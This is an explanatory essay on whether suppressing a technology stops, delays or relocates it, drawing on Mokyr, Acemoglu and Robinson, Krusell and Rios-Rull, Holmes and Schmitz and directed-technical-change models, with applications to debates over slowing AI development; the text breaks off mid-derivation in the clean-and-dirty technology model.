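# Does suppressing a technology stop it or move it elsewhere? The evidence from economic history and its bearing on slowing AI

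## What it means to suppress a technology and to redirect it

Guilds, rulers, mobs, legislatures and scientists have all tried to stop or hold back a technology. Some of these technologies disappeared for generations, some arrived late, some moved to another town or country, and some gave way to a different line of invention. Which of these outcomes is most common, and what determines the outcome in each case, are questions for economic history.

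In 2026 it also became a political problem. That September, the heads of several leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown of AI development (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026), but President Trump rejected the idea. Opponents of a slowdown expect rivals abroad to gain whatever one country gives up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Supporters answer that societies have held technologies back before. In a social-media thread, Thierry (2026) lists human cloning and supersonic flight over land as examples. Some supporters accept part of the objection. In *Chapter 8* of an essay against building AI that could replace people, Aguirre (2025) concedes that developers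 can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving.

Two economists have shaped much of the scholarly discussion. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University and Tel Aviv University, received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). One of those prerequisites is a society open to new techniques. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr (1992) complained that historians paid too little attention to the people who kept new techniques out. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 prize with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for showing how much a country's institutions matter for its prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024). In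 his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) draws a parallel between the uneven spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and present decisions about AI.

### What counts as suppression

Suppression means any deliberate act outside the market that stops or delays the invention, production or use of a technology. Mokyr observed that people who feel threatened by a new technique seldom try to compete with it in the market. They turn instead to licensing, safety regulation, tariffs or control over education and research. If those fail, they strike, burn workshops or attack people.

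The definition excludes technologies that simply lost customers. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by Matthijs Maas, reports that electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined as buyers came to prefer touring in petrol cars. Another of the essay's examples, mechanised sawmills in England, is harder to classify. Investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. There was no ban, so this was not strictly suppression, but the mistaken belief had much the same effect as a ban.

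Calling a technology "suppressed" does not imply that the people who blocked it were wrong. Mokyr remarks that most innovations are duds. Some that succeeded commercially, such as asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, probably did more harm than good. Historians can sometimes tell whether resistance spared a society a serious mistake or protected a few people's incomes, but people at the time often could not, because nobody knows whether an invention is an improvement until someone tries it.

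### Invention, first use and spread

A technology passes through at least three stages: invention, first commercial use, and adoption by other users. Long gaps can separate these stages even when nobody opposes the technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

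A block can affect one stage of a technology's development without affecting the others. When a Nuremberg coppersmith devised an improved lathe in 1561, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his craft, which greatly limited its spread but didn't undo the invention. The automobile was invented in Germany, but blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors there formed a coalition to slow its diffusion. Mokyr reports that by 1914 Germans made and owned far fewer cars than the French or the British. A rule can also take effect between invention and first use. Grace cites a US ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes throat infections and more serious illnesses.

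The stage at which a technology is suppressed affects how easily it can move elsewhere. If a town forbids a machine that already exists, another town can still pick up the knowledge, whereas a ban imposed before anyone has worked out the idea leaves less to pick up. But Mokyr argues that strong resistance to adoption also discourages people from coming up with new ideas, because few inventors will spend years on a device they expect never to sell. A ban that covers only use can therefore reduce invention as well, and archives hold no record of the inventions that were never made.

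### Outcomes, and the counterfactual behind each

The effect of suppressing a technology is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the suppression. Historians can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it from places, periods or technologies that the suppression did not affect. Most disputes about whether a ban worked are disputes about that estimate.

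Suppression has stopped a technology only if nobody anywhere makes or uses it and somebody otherwise would have. A device that could never have worked would also be absent, and sceptics use this to explain away apparent successes. The Verfassungsblog essay describes a habit of assuming that a state that gave up a weapon must have seen that it was not viable. A campaigner can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a treaty with preventing something no government wanted. Thierry compares President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s with the nine that have them today. The difference measures the effect of treaties and export controls only if the warning was a fair estimate of what would have happened without them, and leaders who issue warnings have reasons to pick high numbers.

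Measuring a delay requires estimating when the technology would otherwise have arrived. A long wait is little evidence of suppression by itself. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. The English law of 1551 against gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth, is a better candidate for a delay caused by suppression, since the machine already existed, workers fought it fiercely, and Parliament did not repeal the law until 1809. Even here, the length of the delay depends on how fast clothiers would have adopted the mill if they had been free to.

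Relocation means that blocking a technology in one place causes people to develop or use it more in another. Barthélemy Thimonnier's sewing machine met violent opposition in France, and the sewing machine later flourished in the United States. This counts as relocation only if Americans would have done less with sewing machines without the French opposition. The other place can also be in the same country. According to Mokyr, the woollen industry declined in the west of England, where workers organised well against machinery, while other English regions went ahead.

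In substitution, inventors or users switch to a different technology, which may serve the same need or another one. In the early 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. The counterfactual here is how much the agency would have spent on the second technology, simulation, anyway. Redirection means either relocation or substitution.

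Finally, work can continue in secret. The record then wrongly shows that it stopped, so historians have to doubt their account of what happened as well as their estimate of what would have happened without the suppression. For example, traces of the banned gig mill appear in seventeenth-century England under another name, the "mozing mill". Mokyr still judges that the authorities enforced the law, so the evasion was presumably small.

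Blocking a technology can have several of these results at once, and whether it succeeds depends on what the people blocking it wanted. Artisans who smash a machine to protect their trade succeed, at least for a while, if the machine goes to another country. They lose later if cheap foreign goods arrive, which is why Mokyr thinks free trade weakened such groups in Britain. People who fear that a technology will harm everyone wherever it is used have failed as soon as it moves to another country.

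### The leakage rate

When one country taxes carbon and factories move to another, climate economists measure the shift with the leakage rate. Applied to technology, this rate is the activity gained elsewhere divided by the activity lost where the suppression took place. If a ban removes 100 units of activity at home and causes 60 units to appear abroad, leakage is 60 percent and the world total falls by 40 units.

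In symbols, let H₀ and A₀ stand for activity at home and abroad without the ban, and H₁ and A₁ for activity with it. Then

leakage rate = (A₁ − A₀) / (H₀ − H₁)

and the world total falls by (H₀ − H₁) × (1 − leakage rate). Both H₀ and A₀ are counterfactuals. The tempting shortcut is to use the figures from just before the ban in their place, and it can go badly wrong. Say that foreign activity stood at 20 units before the ban and at 80 afterwards. The shortcut gives a gain of 60. If the foreign industry was already growing and would have reached 65 units in any event, the ban caused only 15 of the 60. Leakage is then 15 percent, and the world has 85 fewer units than it would have had. The error can run the other way too: if the foreign industry had been shrinking, the shortcut understates leakage.

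The argument over AI often combines two fears: that restraint will push development to other countries, and that the restrained country will lose its lead. The leakage rate measures only the first. If a rival carries on exactly as it would have done anyway, leakage is zero and the world total falls by everything the restrained country gave up, but that country may still lose its lead. Johnson's remark about China's advantage is, on its face, a worry about the lead. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) addresses that worry directly and argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

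Leakage can exceed 100 percent if the new location suits the technology better than the old one. It can also be negative if foreign firms depend on ideas from the country that imposes the ban, because stopping the work at home then slows them down too. Claims that suppression is futile usually assume a rate near 100 percent without giving a figure, but even at 60 percent leakage, suppression eliminates 40 percent of the activity. Grace objects to a related assumption, that a regulation is worthless unless it obstructs every dangerous project.

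How much a 40 percent reduction helps depends on the harm. If damage grows with the amount of activity, the reduction is worth having. If a single project anywhere can do the damage, the world total matters less than the date on which the first project gets there, and a rate expressed in units doesn't show that date. A reduction may also lose its value over time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that whatever computing power escapes a restriction becomes more potent as algorithms improve. The rate also doesn't measure substitution, since inventors who switch to another technology add nothing to the count of the first one, at home or abroad.

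### What each kind of evidence can prove

Theory derives conclusions from stated assumptions, such as that a ruler expects to lose power if factories spread. It can show that a block might last, and under what conditions, but not that any block did last or how large its effect was. Case histories add details that theory lacks, such as who asked for the ban, who enforced it, and where the inventor went next. One well-documented case can refute a universal claim, such as that no valuable technology has ever been held back, but establishing how often suppression succeeds requires much more evidence.

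The known cases are unrepresentative, a problem called selection bias. Failed attempts at suppression are easy to remember, because the technology is all around us and the people who fought it look foolish. Technologies that were never built tend to end up as obscure footnotes, as the Verfassungsblog essay notes, and many probably never entered the written record at all. Correcting for this by collecting successes creates the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because it might harm others. Its companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Such lists show that restraint happens, but without the cases in which people gave in to temptation, they cannot show how common restraint is or which circumstances favour it. Governments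 abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. This count is somewhat more useful because it includes the programmes they didn't abandon, but it doesn't show why each government stopped.

Statistical comparisons cover many places and can reveal a pattern that no single case would, but the pattern alone doesn't establish its cause. In Acemoglu's lecture, a World Bank index of the rule of law accounts for 56 percent of the variation in (log) income per head across countries. Good courts may make countries rich, rich countries may be able to pay for good courts, or something else may produce both. Similarly, if a town had strong guilds and few machines, the guilds may have kept the machines out, or people in a declining town may have held on to their guilds.

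A natural experiment is a historical event that affected some places, people or fields and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied, so that a researcher can compare the two groups. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used a related method to study how colonial institutions affected present-day income. They reasoned that Europeans settled less where disease killed more of them, that settlement shaped early institutions, and that those institutions persisted. They could therefore use settler mortality to isolate differences in institutions that present-day income could not have caused. The inference holds only if the old disease environment does not affect present-day income in any other way, and no data can fully settle whether that is true.

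Relocation complicates this kind of study because the places without the ban may receive the displaced work. In the example with 60 percent leakage, home activity falls by 100 units and foreign activity rises by 60. A researcher who treats the foreign country as the unaffected group will report a relative loss of 160 units, although the home country lost 100 and the world lost 40. To tell these figures apart, the researcher needs a third place that neither imposed the ban nor took in the displaced work.

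## Theories of who blocks a technology and whether the block can last

A new technique can make a society richer and still leave some of its members worse off. Economists who study suppression mostly agree that it comes from people who lose from a technique or fear they will, but they disagree about which losers matter. Mokyr emphasizes artisans and workers whose skills lose their value, while Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize rulers who might lose power. The answer affects how long a block can last, because a ruling class may stay in power long after a generation of artisans has retired.

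### Losers outside the market

A shopper who dislikes a new product can refuse to buy it, but can't stop other people from buying it. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, sees this as a major reason why opponents of a technology turn to politics. A handloom weaver can't vote against the power loom in the market, but can oppose it through a guild, a court, a parliament or a riot.

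Mokyr treats this resistance as rational and asks who has most to lose. Owners of machines seldom resist, because they can invest in whatever replaces their machines. In Lancashire, mill owners whose water-power sites lost their value bought steam engines. The exceptions tend to be people who can't afford to switch, such as the eighteenth-century Norwegian fishermen who opposed fishing with multiple lines when only their better-off neighbours could pay for the equipment and boats. Skilled workers are in a different position, because they can't sell one skill and buy another. A middle-aged craftsman may have decades of earnings tied up in a method that a factory makes worthless, and he bears that loss even if his children will adapt easily.

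If a new technique raises total income, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Mokyr thinks direct compensation is rare. Someone would have to identify the losers, measure their losses, guard against exaggerated claims, and persuade many scattered winners to pay.

He summarises the struggle in a decision rule. Let the outcome be 1 if a society adopts a technique and 0 if it does not. Then

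G = aG_M + bG_D + (1 − a − b)G_V

G_M is the market's decision, in which firms adopt the technique if it raises their profits. G_D is the decision of whoever has the authority to make it, which may be a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator or even a violent mob. G_V is the result of a vote, such as a referendum. The weights a and b are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Mokyr interprets them as the share of cases that each arena decides, or as the probability that a given case ends up there. The market decides every case only if a = 1.

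A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for votes, and that firms and voters want a machine but the authorities oppose it. Then G = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, a 70 percent chance of adoption. If the machine's opponents win over the voters, the chance falls only to 60 percent. If they instead persuade parliament to require a licence for such machines, so that a drops to 0.2 and b rises to 0.7, the chance falls to 30 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about the machine. In Mokyr's view, much of the political conflict over technology is about the rules that set these weights, with each side wanting the decision made where it has the advantage. For example, a poor majority can vote down something that the rich would buy, because a referendum counts everyone's vote equally while a market weights people by their purchasing power.

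Who wins depends partly on how concentrated the gains and losses are. Mokyr draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. If a machine ruins 500 weavers and saves every household a few pence on cloth, the weavers will petition and the households probably won't. Olson's logic also explains some exceptions. In Sweden and West Germany after 1945, unions joined coalitions to raise productivity. Mokyr argues that they did so because they covered so many people that their own members shared widely in the benefits.

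Whether a block lasts also depends on which side the government takes. In the 1560s the armourers of Paris stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet, on the ground that only armourers could make defensive weapons, but King Charles IX overruled them. In late nineteenth-century Germany, small shopkeepers persuaded the major states to put a special tax on department stores.

The rule is more a way to organise such cases than a theory that predicts them. Mokyr gives no equation for a and b, so a historian can explain any outcome afterwards by choosing weights that fit it. The rule also describes one society at a time, so it doesn't cover a technology moving elsewhere after a society rejects it.

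### Cardwell's Law in one economy and in many

Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, had already asked what happens if such struggles go on for generations in one economy, and how the outcome changes if there are several. The law is named after Donald Cardwell, a historian of technology who observed that no society stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr simulated the process with urn models, which represent chance as drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the best-known kind, each draw changes the mix of balls for the next, so early draws have lasting effects.

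Innovation creates losers, who form pressure groups and try to turn the political system against further innovation. Whether they succeed on any one occasion is partly a matter of chance, but institutions adapt to the result. For example, a victory for a pressure group might leave behind a licensing law that makes its next victory easier. Mokyr found that, under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ends up in technological stagnation, which is an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave.

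If an economy's yearly risk of falling into permanent stagnation never drops below some fixed level above zero, its chance of escaping forever is zero. With an illustrative risk of 1 percent a year (the figures here are not Mokyr's), one economy has a 0.99²⁰⁰ chance of staying creative for 200 years, or about 13 percent. With ten independent economies at the same risk, the chance that at least one is still creative after 200 years is 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁰, or about 76 percent.

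In Mokyr's simulation, Cardwell's Law does not hold for a world of competing economies, even if it holds for each of them separately. Having ten economies instead of one is not enough to produce this result. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of ceasing to be creative, the chance that any of the ten is still creative after 1,000 years is about 0.04 percent. For progress to continue indefinitely, competition must also have some other effect, such as forcing stagnant economies to reopen or making creative ones less likely to close. David Hume suggested a mechanism of this sort in 1742, in a passage that Mokyr quotes. Hume thought that neighbouring independent states spur one another on, and that their small size limits the power of any one authority.

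The protection disappears if the economies coordinate, so that a single decision binds all ten. The chance of 200 creative years then falls back to 13 percent, the same as for one economy. If half of the yearly risk comes from joint decisions and half from separate ones, the chance is about 36 percent. The chance is far lower if all the others copy the first economy to close, because progress then survives only if none of the ten closes in 200 years. The probability of that is about two in a billion.

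The same reasoning works against people who want to stop a dangerous technology everywhere. If ten separate bans are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35 percent. A common ban, or one that other countries readily copy, removes much of that difficulty, but it would also remove just as much of the safeguard against a mistaken ban on something useful.

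### Rulers who fear replacement

Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that economic losses explain why powerful people block technology. A group strong enough to keep a technology out could instead let it in and use its power to take a share of the gains. If it blocks the technology anyway, it probably fears that it would lose that power once the technology arrived. Their paper *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) presents a model of this argument.

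A ruler taxes citizens' output, which depends on the level of technology, A. In each period the ruler can adopt a better technology at no cost, raising A to αA, where α is greater than 1. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace the ruler and decide whether to do so. The cost depends partly on luck and can be negative, for instance if the ruler is so incompetent that the country would gain from any replacement. A new ruler always adopts the better technology.

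Replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology costs μ on average, as a fraction of A. Replacing one who has blocked it costs γμ on average, where γ is at least 1. So μ measures the ruler's advantage as the incumbent, and γ measures how much of that advantage adoption destroys. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 below the average to 0.5 above it.

Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why adopting a new technology might weaken a ruler. New industry may enrich rivals. It may also weaken the ruler's defences. If an army knows which few regions are rebellious, it can concentrate there, but if a new technology could cause unrest anywhere, the same soldiers have to spread out across the country. A ruler has also presumably survived so far by being well suited to existing conditions, which the technology would change.

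The citizens' choice is simple. If the ruler has adopted the technology, a newcomer has nothing extra to offer, so they replace the ruler only if the cost is below zero. If the ruler has blocked it, a newcomer brings an improvement worth α − 1, and they replace the ruler whenever the cost is below that. The ruler's chances of survival are therefore

after adopting: ½ + μ

after blocking: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

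with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A ruler who adopts and survives also collects taxes on an output α times as large. Blocking pays if

½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

If both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, this rearranges to γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ). If adoption did not erode the ruler's advantage, γ would equal 1 and the condition could never hold. Acemoglu and Robinson call the fear behind this condition the political replacement effect. The name comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already had.

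To illustrate how the choice changes with μ, suppose the new technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and γ = 3.

| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival after adopting | The same, times 1.1 for higher taxes | Chance of survival after blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopts |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | blocks |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | blocks |
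| 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.00 | adopts |

A ruler adopts the technology either with no advantage, because the citizens would throw out anyone who failed to, or with an overwhelming one, because there is little to fear. Rulers block it when their advantage, μ, is in between, here from about 0.08 to 0.41, where competition is too weak to force adoption but strong enough to be a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in the working-paper version of *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why blocking becomes more likely and then less likely as μ rises. At first, a larger advantage gives the ruler more to lose by adopting. But once a ruler who blocks is certain to survive, any further advantage can only make adoption safer.

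The citizens cannot credibly promise the ruler a pension, because a ruler who has lost power cannot enforce the promise.

Two extensions of Acemoglu and Robinson's model affect how long a block lasts. In the basic version, the ruler's choice doesn't depend on the level of technology, so if one ruler finds it worthwhile to block, every later ruler will too, and technology improves only when a newcomer takes over. Acemoglu and Robinson then add an income from office that doesn't grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. The larger this income, the more likely rulers are to block. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it increases what new industry would yield. In the extended model, each newcomer raises the level of technology a little, and if it ever passes a certain threshold, even secure incumbents stop blocking for good, though possibly after a very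 long delay. With some values of the other parameters, the threshold is infinite and the blocking never ends.

The other extension adds a foreign threat. A hostile country may invade, and it is less likely to succeed against a more productive country, so blocking now carries a second risk of losing power. If the threat is serious enough that neither choice makes the ruler safe, adoption raises the chance of avoiding conquest by a factor of α. In the numerical example, the range in which the ruler blocks shrinks from 0.08–0.41 to roughly 0.11–0.33, so the threat makes blocking less attractive but does not rule it out. A lost war may also weaken a ruler at home, which in this model could push a formerly secure ruler into the range where rulers block.

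Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the nineteenth century. They place the United States at the competitive end of the scale and Britain at the secure end, since its landed aristocracy controlled the House of Lords. Russia and Austria-Hungary, whose rulers distrusted railways, fall in between. British landowners accepted industrialisation although it reduced the value of their land, which is the paper's best evidence against the view that economic losses determine who blocks a technology. Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. The theory also predicts adoption at both ends of the scale, so it can fit almost any country that industrialised unless someone measures the security of its rulers independently and beforehand.

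Their objection to Mokyr is also weaker for guilds than for kings. A king who lets in a machine can tax its owner, but most guilds could not tax other people's income, so keeping the machine out was their main way to protect their own.

### Voters with old skills

The citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model always welcome better technology. Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, show how a majority could vote against it. People in their model live for three periods. Anyone who spends the first two working with one technology can manage it in the third, but the skill is useless with any other. In every period, everyone votes on whether the young may learn a new, better technology.

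Managers of existing technologies want new technology banned. They earn more when ordinary workers are plentiful, and a young person who leaves to learn something new can't work for them. The young want the new technology, and older people without skills generally do too, since they compete with the young for the same jobs.

The middle-aged have the hardest choice. In an economy that has stopped adopting new technologies, they are still ordinary workers, so their wages would rise now if some of the young left to study. But they expect to be managers in the next period, when they will want as many workers as possible. Their future interest matters more to them, so they vote for the ban. The ban also helps them because it leaves an electorate that will vote for another one in the next period.

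Krusell and Rios-Rull computed the outcome for a tiny economy with three people in each generation, in which every new technology is 2.2 times as productive as the last. Of the 28 possible starting distributions of skills, 16 led to permanent stagnation and 12 to permanent growth. Banning new technology for a single period caused the growing economy to end in stagnation, but lifting the ban for a single period in the stagnant economy did not prevent it from returning to stagnation. These proportions can't be applied to real societies, whose starting points are not 28 equally likely cases. The example does show that voters who look ahead and understand their own interests can reject a technology more than twice as productive as the one they have.

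The same economists' later paper, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), has a more hopeful result. In its model, the economy goes through a long cycle in which people who profit from existing technologies have enough influence to prohibit new ones, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. The delay lasts about as long as it takes the incumbents to retire, whereas the earlier paper predicts a permanent block.

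In the 1992 version, a government can only permit or forbid the new technology. Krusell and Rios-Rull acknowledge that both predictions might change fundamentally if it could also pay the losers. A candidate could then offer growth together with a payment to the managers, and might well win.

### Trade between areas

All of these blocks protect someone's income, but only if customers cannot buy elsewhere. Holmes and Schmitz (1995), in *Resistance to New Technology and Trade Between Areas*, model this with two areas. In area A, workers skilled in an old technology can put up barriers to a new one by spending resources, for instance on lobbying. In area B, barriers would take too many resources, so B always uses the new technology.

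If goods can't move between the areas, the workers in A will, under some conditions, put up a barrier, and it works. Once trade opens, cheaper goods from B displace the goods that A makes in the old way. The barrier now protects jobs that are disappearing anyway, and the workers stop paying for it. Suppose that the new technology would cost them 100 units of income and the barrier costs 30. Without trade, the barrier saves them a net 70. If imports would destroy 90 of the 100 in any case, it saves them 10 at a cost of 30. (These figures are only for illustration.)

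Holmes and Schmitz support the idea with sketches of three industries. Nobody can import a finished house, and resistance to new methods in American construction has been strong. Cars can be imported, but Europe was more closed to Japanese cars than the United States was, and its carmakers were slower to adopt Japan's "lean" methods. In the American dairy industry, opponents of a genetically engineered growth hormone that makes cows produce more milk failed to block it, according to Holmes and Schmitz, because the market for milk was too large. The sketches make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the two economists got the idea from industries like these, and European and American carmakers differed in many ways besides their exposure to imports.

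Skilled groups may agree to open trade even if it destroys their barriers. In a second model, Holmes and Schmitz make the two areas identical and let people vote on opening the border. Each group loses its own protection but gains as a customer when the other groups lose theirs. If that gain is large enough, all the groups can agree to open trade, which commits them to giving up their barriers together. Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente later found another reason why large markets weaken resistance. Adoption is more profitable in a larger market and less likely to reduce the earnings of the people who supply the firm with labour and other inputs, so they have less reason to oppose it.

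A group threatened by a new machine has an obvious reason to keep out imports as well as the machine. Mokyr suggests that since the Industrial Revolution, more battles over technology may have been fought over free trade than over anything else, because protecting a domestic industry often meant protecting an obsolete technique. He doesn't think innovation requires free trade, though. Britain remained protectionist until the 1840s and the United States was highly protectionist in the late nineteenth century, yet both were very open to innovation. The United States had an enormous internal market, which may have partly substituted for free trade.

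An agreement between the groups in both areas would also stop the mechanism from working. If the skilled workers of A and B could enforce a common ban, neither group would face cheaper goods from the other area, so trade would no longer give them a reason to drop their opposition.

### Relocation and delay in the models

Of these models, only Holmes and Schmitz's allows production to move from a place that blocks a technology to one that does not, and even in that model such moves should be rare. A group that expects to be undercut gives up its barrier before the industry leaves, so relocation matters mostly as a threat. When historians find an industry that did leave, one of the model's assumptions must have failed. The group may have misjudged the competition, its members may have been too close to retirement to care, or they may have been pursuing something other than income.

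Bombay's cotton mills are a possible example. The city lost much of its market to other areas in the 1920s and 1930s, and one explanation Mokyr cites is that its unions militantly fought changes in mill practice. On this account the unions kept resisting while the trade moved away, which is not what we would expect from the model. But he also cites research by Susan Wolcott showing that workers in Ahmedabad and Sholapur blocked larger spindles too. If resistance was common elsewhere in India, it can explain only part of Bombay's decline.

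Under Cardwell's Law, progress ends in one economy and continues in others, so technological leadership moves. This is relocation only if the end of progress in one economy speeds it up elsewhere, perhaps because inventors emigrate, and the law does not require that. People do not move between countries in Acemoglu and Robinson's model or in Krusell and Rios-Rull's. The first model includes a hostile foreign power whose level of technology does not respond to the ruler's ban, and the second has no foreign countries. In these models, a ban can cause delay or lasting stagnation at home but has no effect elsewhere.

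The models differ on when a delay should end. If rulers are the obstacle, it should end when the ruler changes, a serious foreign threat appears, or technology reaches a level that makes the gains too large to refuse. If workers with old skills are the obstacle, it should end as they retire, or when foreign goods make their resistance pointless. Mokyr also expects technical change to arrive in bursts, because the established order can hold back many innovations at once and they may all come through when its rules give way. A society that starts late might then lose less than the length of the delay suggests.

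### Blocks meant to prevent harm

In the formal models, the new technology is always an improvement. An impartial planner in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would always adopt it, and Krusell and Rios-Rull try to explain policies that seem to have no purpose except to prevent growth. These assumptions make sense for studying guilds and landed elites, but they leave out people who oppose a technology because it might injure others. Conclusions about blocks motivated by self-interest may not apply to those people.

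Mokyr discusses such motives, though not in his equation. The environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power and advanced pesticides is largely about effects on shared resources that markets don't price. He also notes that uncertainty about public health and safety almost always leaves less of the decision to adopt a technology to the market. Disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, create lasting demand for governments to guarantee that new products are safe. Some resistance comes from neither economic losers nor a real hazard. English Protestants associated quinine, the first effective drug against malaria, with the Jesuits, and Mokyr estimates that this delayed its full acceptance in Britain by half a century.

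Trade affects a block differently when people oppose a technology because of the harm it does. People who oppose a factory because it pollutes their river can let it move abroad and import its goods. Moving a technology abroad doesn't protect people who fear a danger that crosses borders. But they also lack the weavers' reason for giving up, since cheap foreign goods don't reduce the danger. They may keep supporting a ban that achieves little, or start pressing for an international one.

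A block that rests on old skills weakens as the people who hold them retire. Opposition that rests on fear of a lasting harm would probably not fade this way, and the young, who always vote for new technology in Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, would have the most years to suffer from the harm. But this kind of opposition usually lacks the concentrated stakes that Olson thought made groups effective. Each member of the public may have only a small interest in avoiding a harm that would be very large in total, while the firms that want to sell the technology have a great deal to gain.

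Some opponents of a new technology want a different new technology instead. Mokyr describes disputes in which two techniques could replace the existing one, and a group uses politics to get the one that the market would not have chosen. He puts advocates of "soft" energy technology, such as Amory Lovins, in this category. The formal models do not cover such opponents, because each model allows only a choice between one new technology and none.

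## Theories of how inventors change course when one path is closed

Inventors usually have more than one thing they could work on. If a law forbids one kind of machine, or a tax makes it unprofitable, some of the people who would have improved it may improve something else. The theory of directed technical change is an attempt to predict when they will switch, based on the profits they can expect from each line of research.

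John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when a factor of production such as labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Thirty years later H. J. Habakkuk argued that a shortage of skilled labour had shaped American machinery in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, recounts this history and criticises the models of the 1960s because their results depended on the exact ad hoc rule they used for the direction of technology. In his own work on the subject, which began with a paper in 1998, researchers choose their projects for profit. He set out to explain why new industrial technology seemed to favour educated workers even more from the 1980s, just as their numbers were growing quickly. If inventors had responded only to scarcity, they would have had less reason to build tools for graduates once graduates became plentiful.

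### Prices and market size

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, explains the direction of research by two forces. The price effect draws inventors towards machines that make expensive goods, which favours scarce factors. The market-size effect draws them towards machines that many people will use, which favours abundant ones. Let H and L be the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and p_H and p_L the prices of the goods that each group makes. The profit from inventing a machine for skilled workers, relative to one for unskilled workers, is

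V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

where β is labour's share in making the goods. The price ratio is the price effect and H/L is the market-size effect. They pull against each other, because more skilled workers make more of their kind of goods and so push down the price.

Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution. This measures how much buyers change the ratio in which they use two things, in percent, when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of one thing cuts its use relative to the other by about 2 percent. Economists call the two things substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

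Suppose there are H skilled workers and L unskilled workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If existing technology stays fixed, the profit from inventing for skilled workers, relative to inventing for unskilled workers, is proportional to (H/L)^((σ−1)/σ). If H doubles and L stays the same, this relative profit rises by 41 percent when σ = 2. It halves when σ = 0.5, because the price of the goods skilled workers produce falls sharply.

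The same reasoning applies to a ban, which shrinks the market for one technology and so gives researchers a reason to leave it. If customers can easily switch to a substitute, their spending moves there, and the larger market attracts researchers. If the two technologies only work together, like a fuel and the engine that burns it, banning one also ruins the market for the other, and researchers have to turn to something that depends on neither.

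### The clean and dirty technology model

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, used the theory to study pollution. In their model, firms combine a clean input and a dirty input to make a final good, and production of the dirty input damages the environment. Each period, every researcher chooses which of the two sectors to work in. A researcher in sector j succeeds with probability η_j. Success makes one machine 1 + γ times as good and earns the researcher a monopoly on it for one period. If s_j is the share of researchers in the sector, its average productivity A_j grows according to

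A_j (this period) = (1 + γη_j s_j) × A_j (last period)

Researchers go where the expected profit is higher. The ratio of clean to dirty profits is

Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

where L_c and L_d are the numbers of workers in each sector and α is the share of machines in production. The four terms are the relative odds of success, the price effect, the market-size effect and the head start that each sector has from earlier research. Prices and employment themselves depend on productivity. Once we allow for that, and ignore progress within the current period, the ratio simplifies to

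Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

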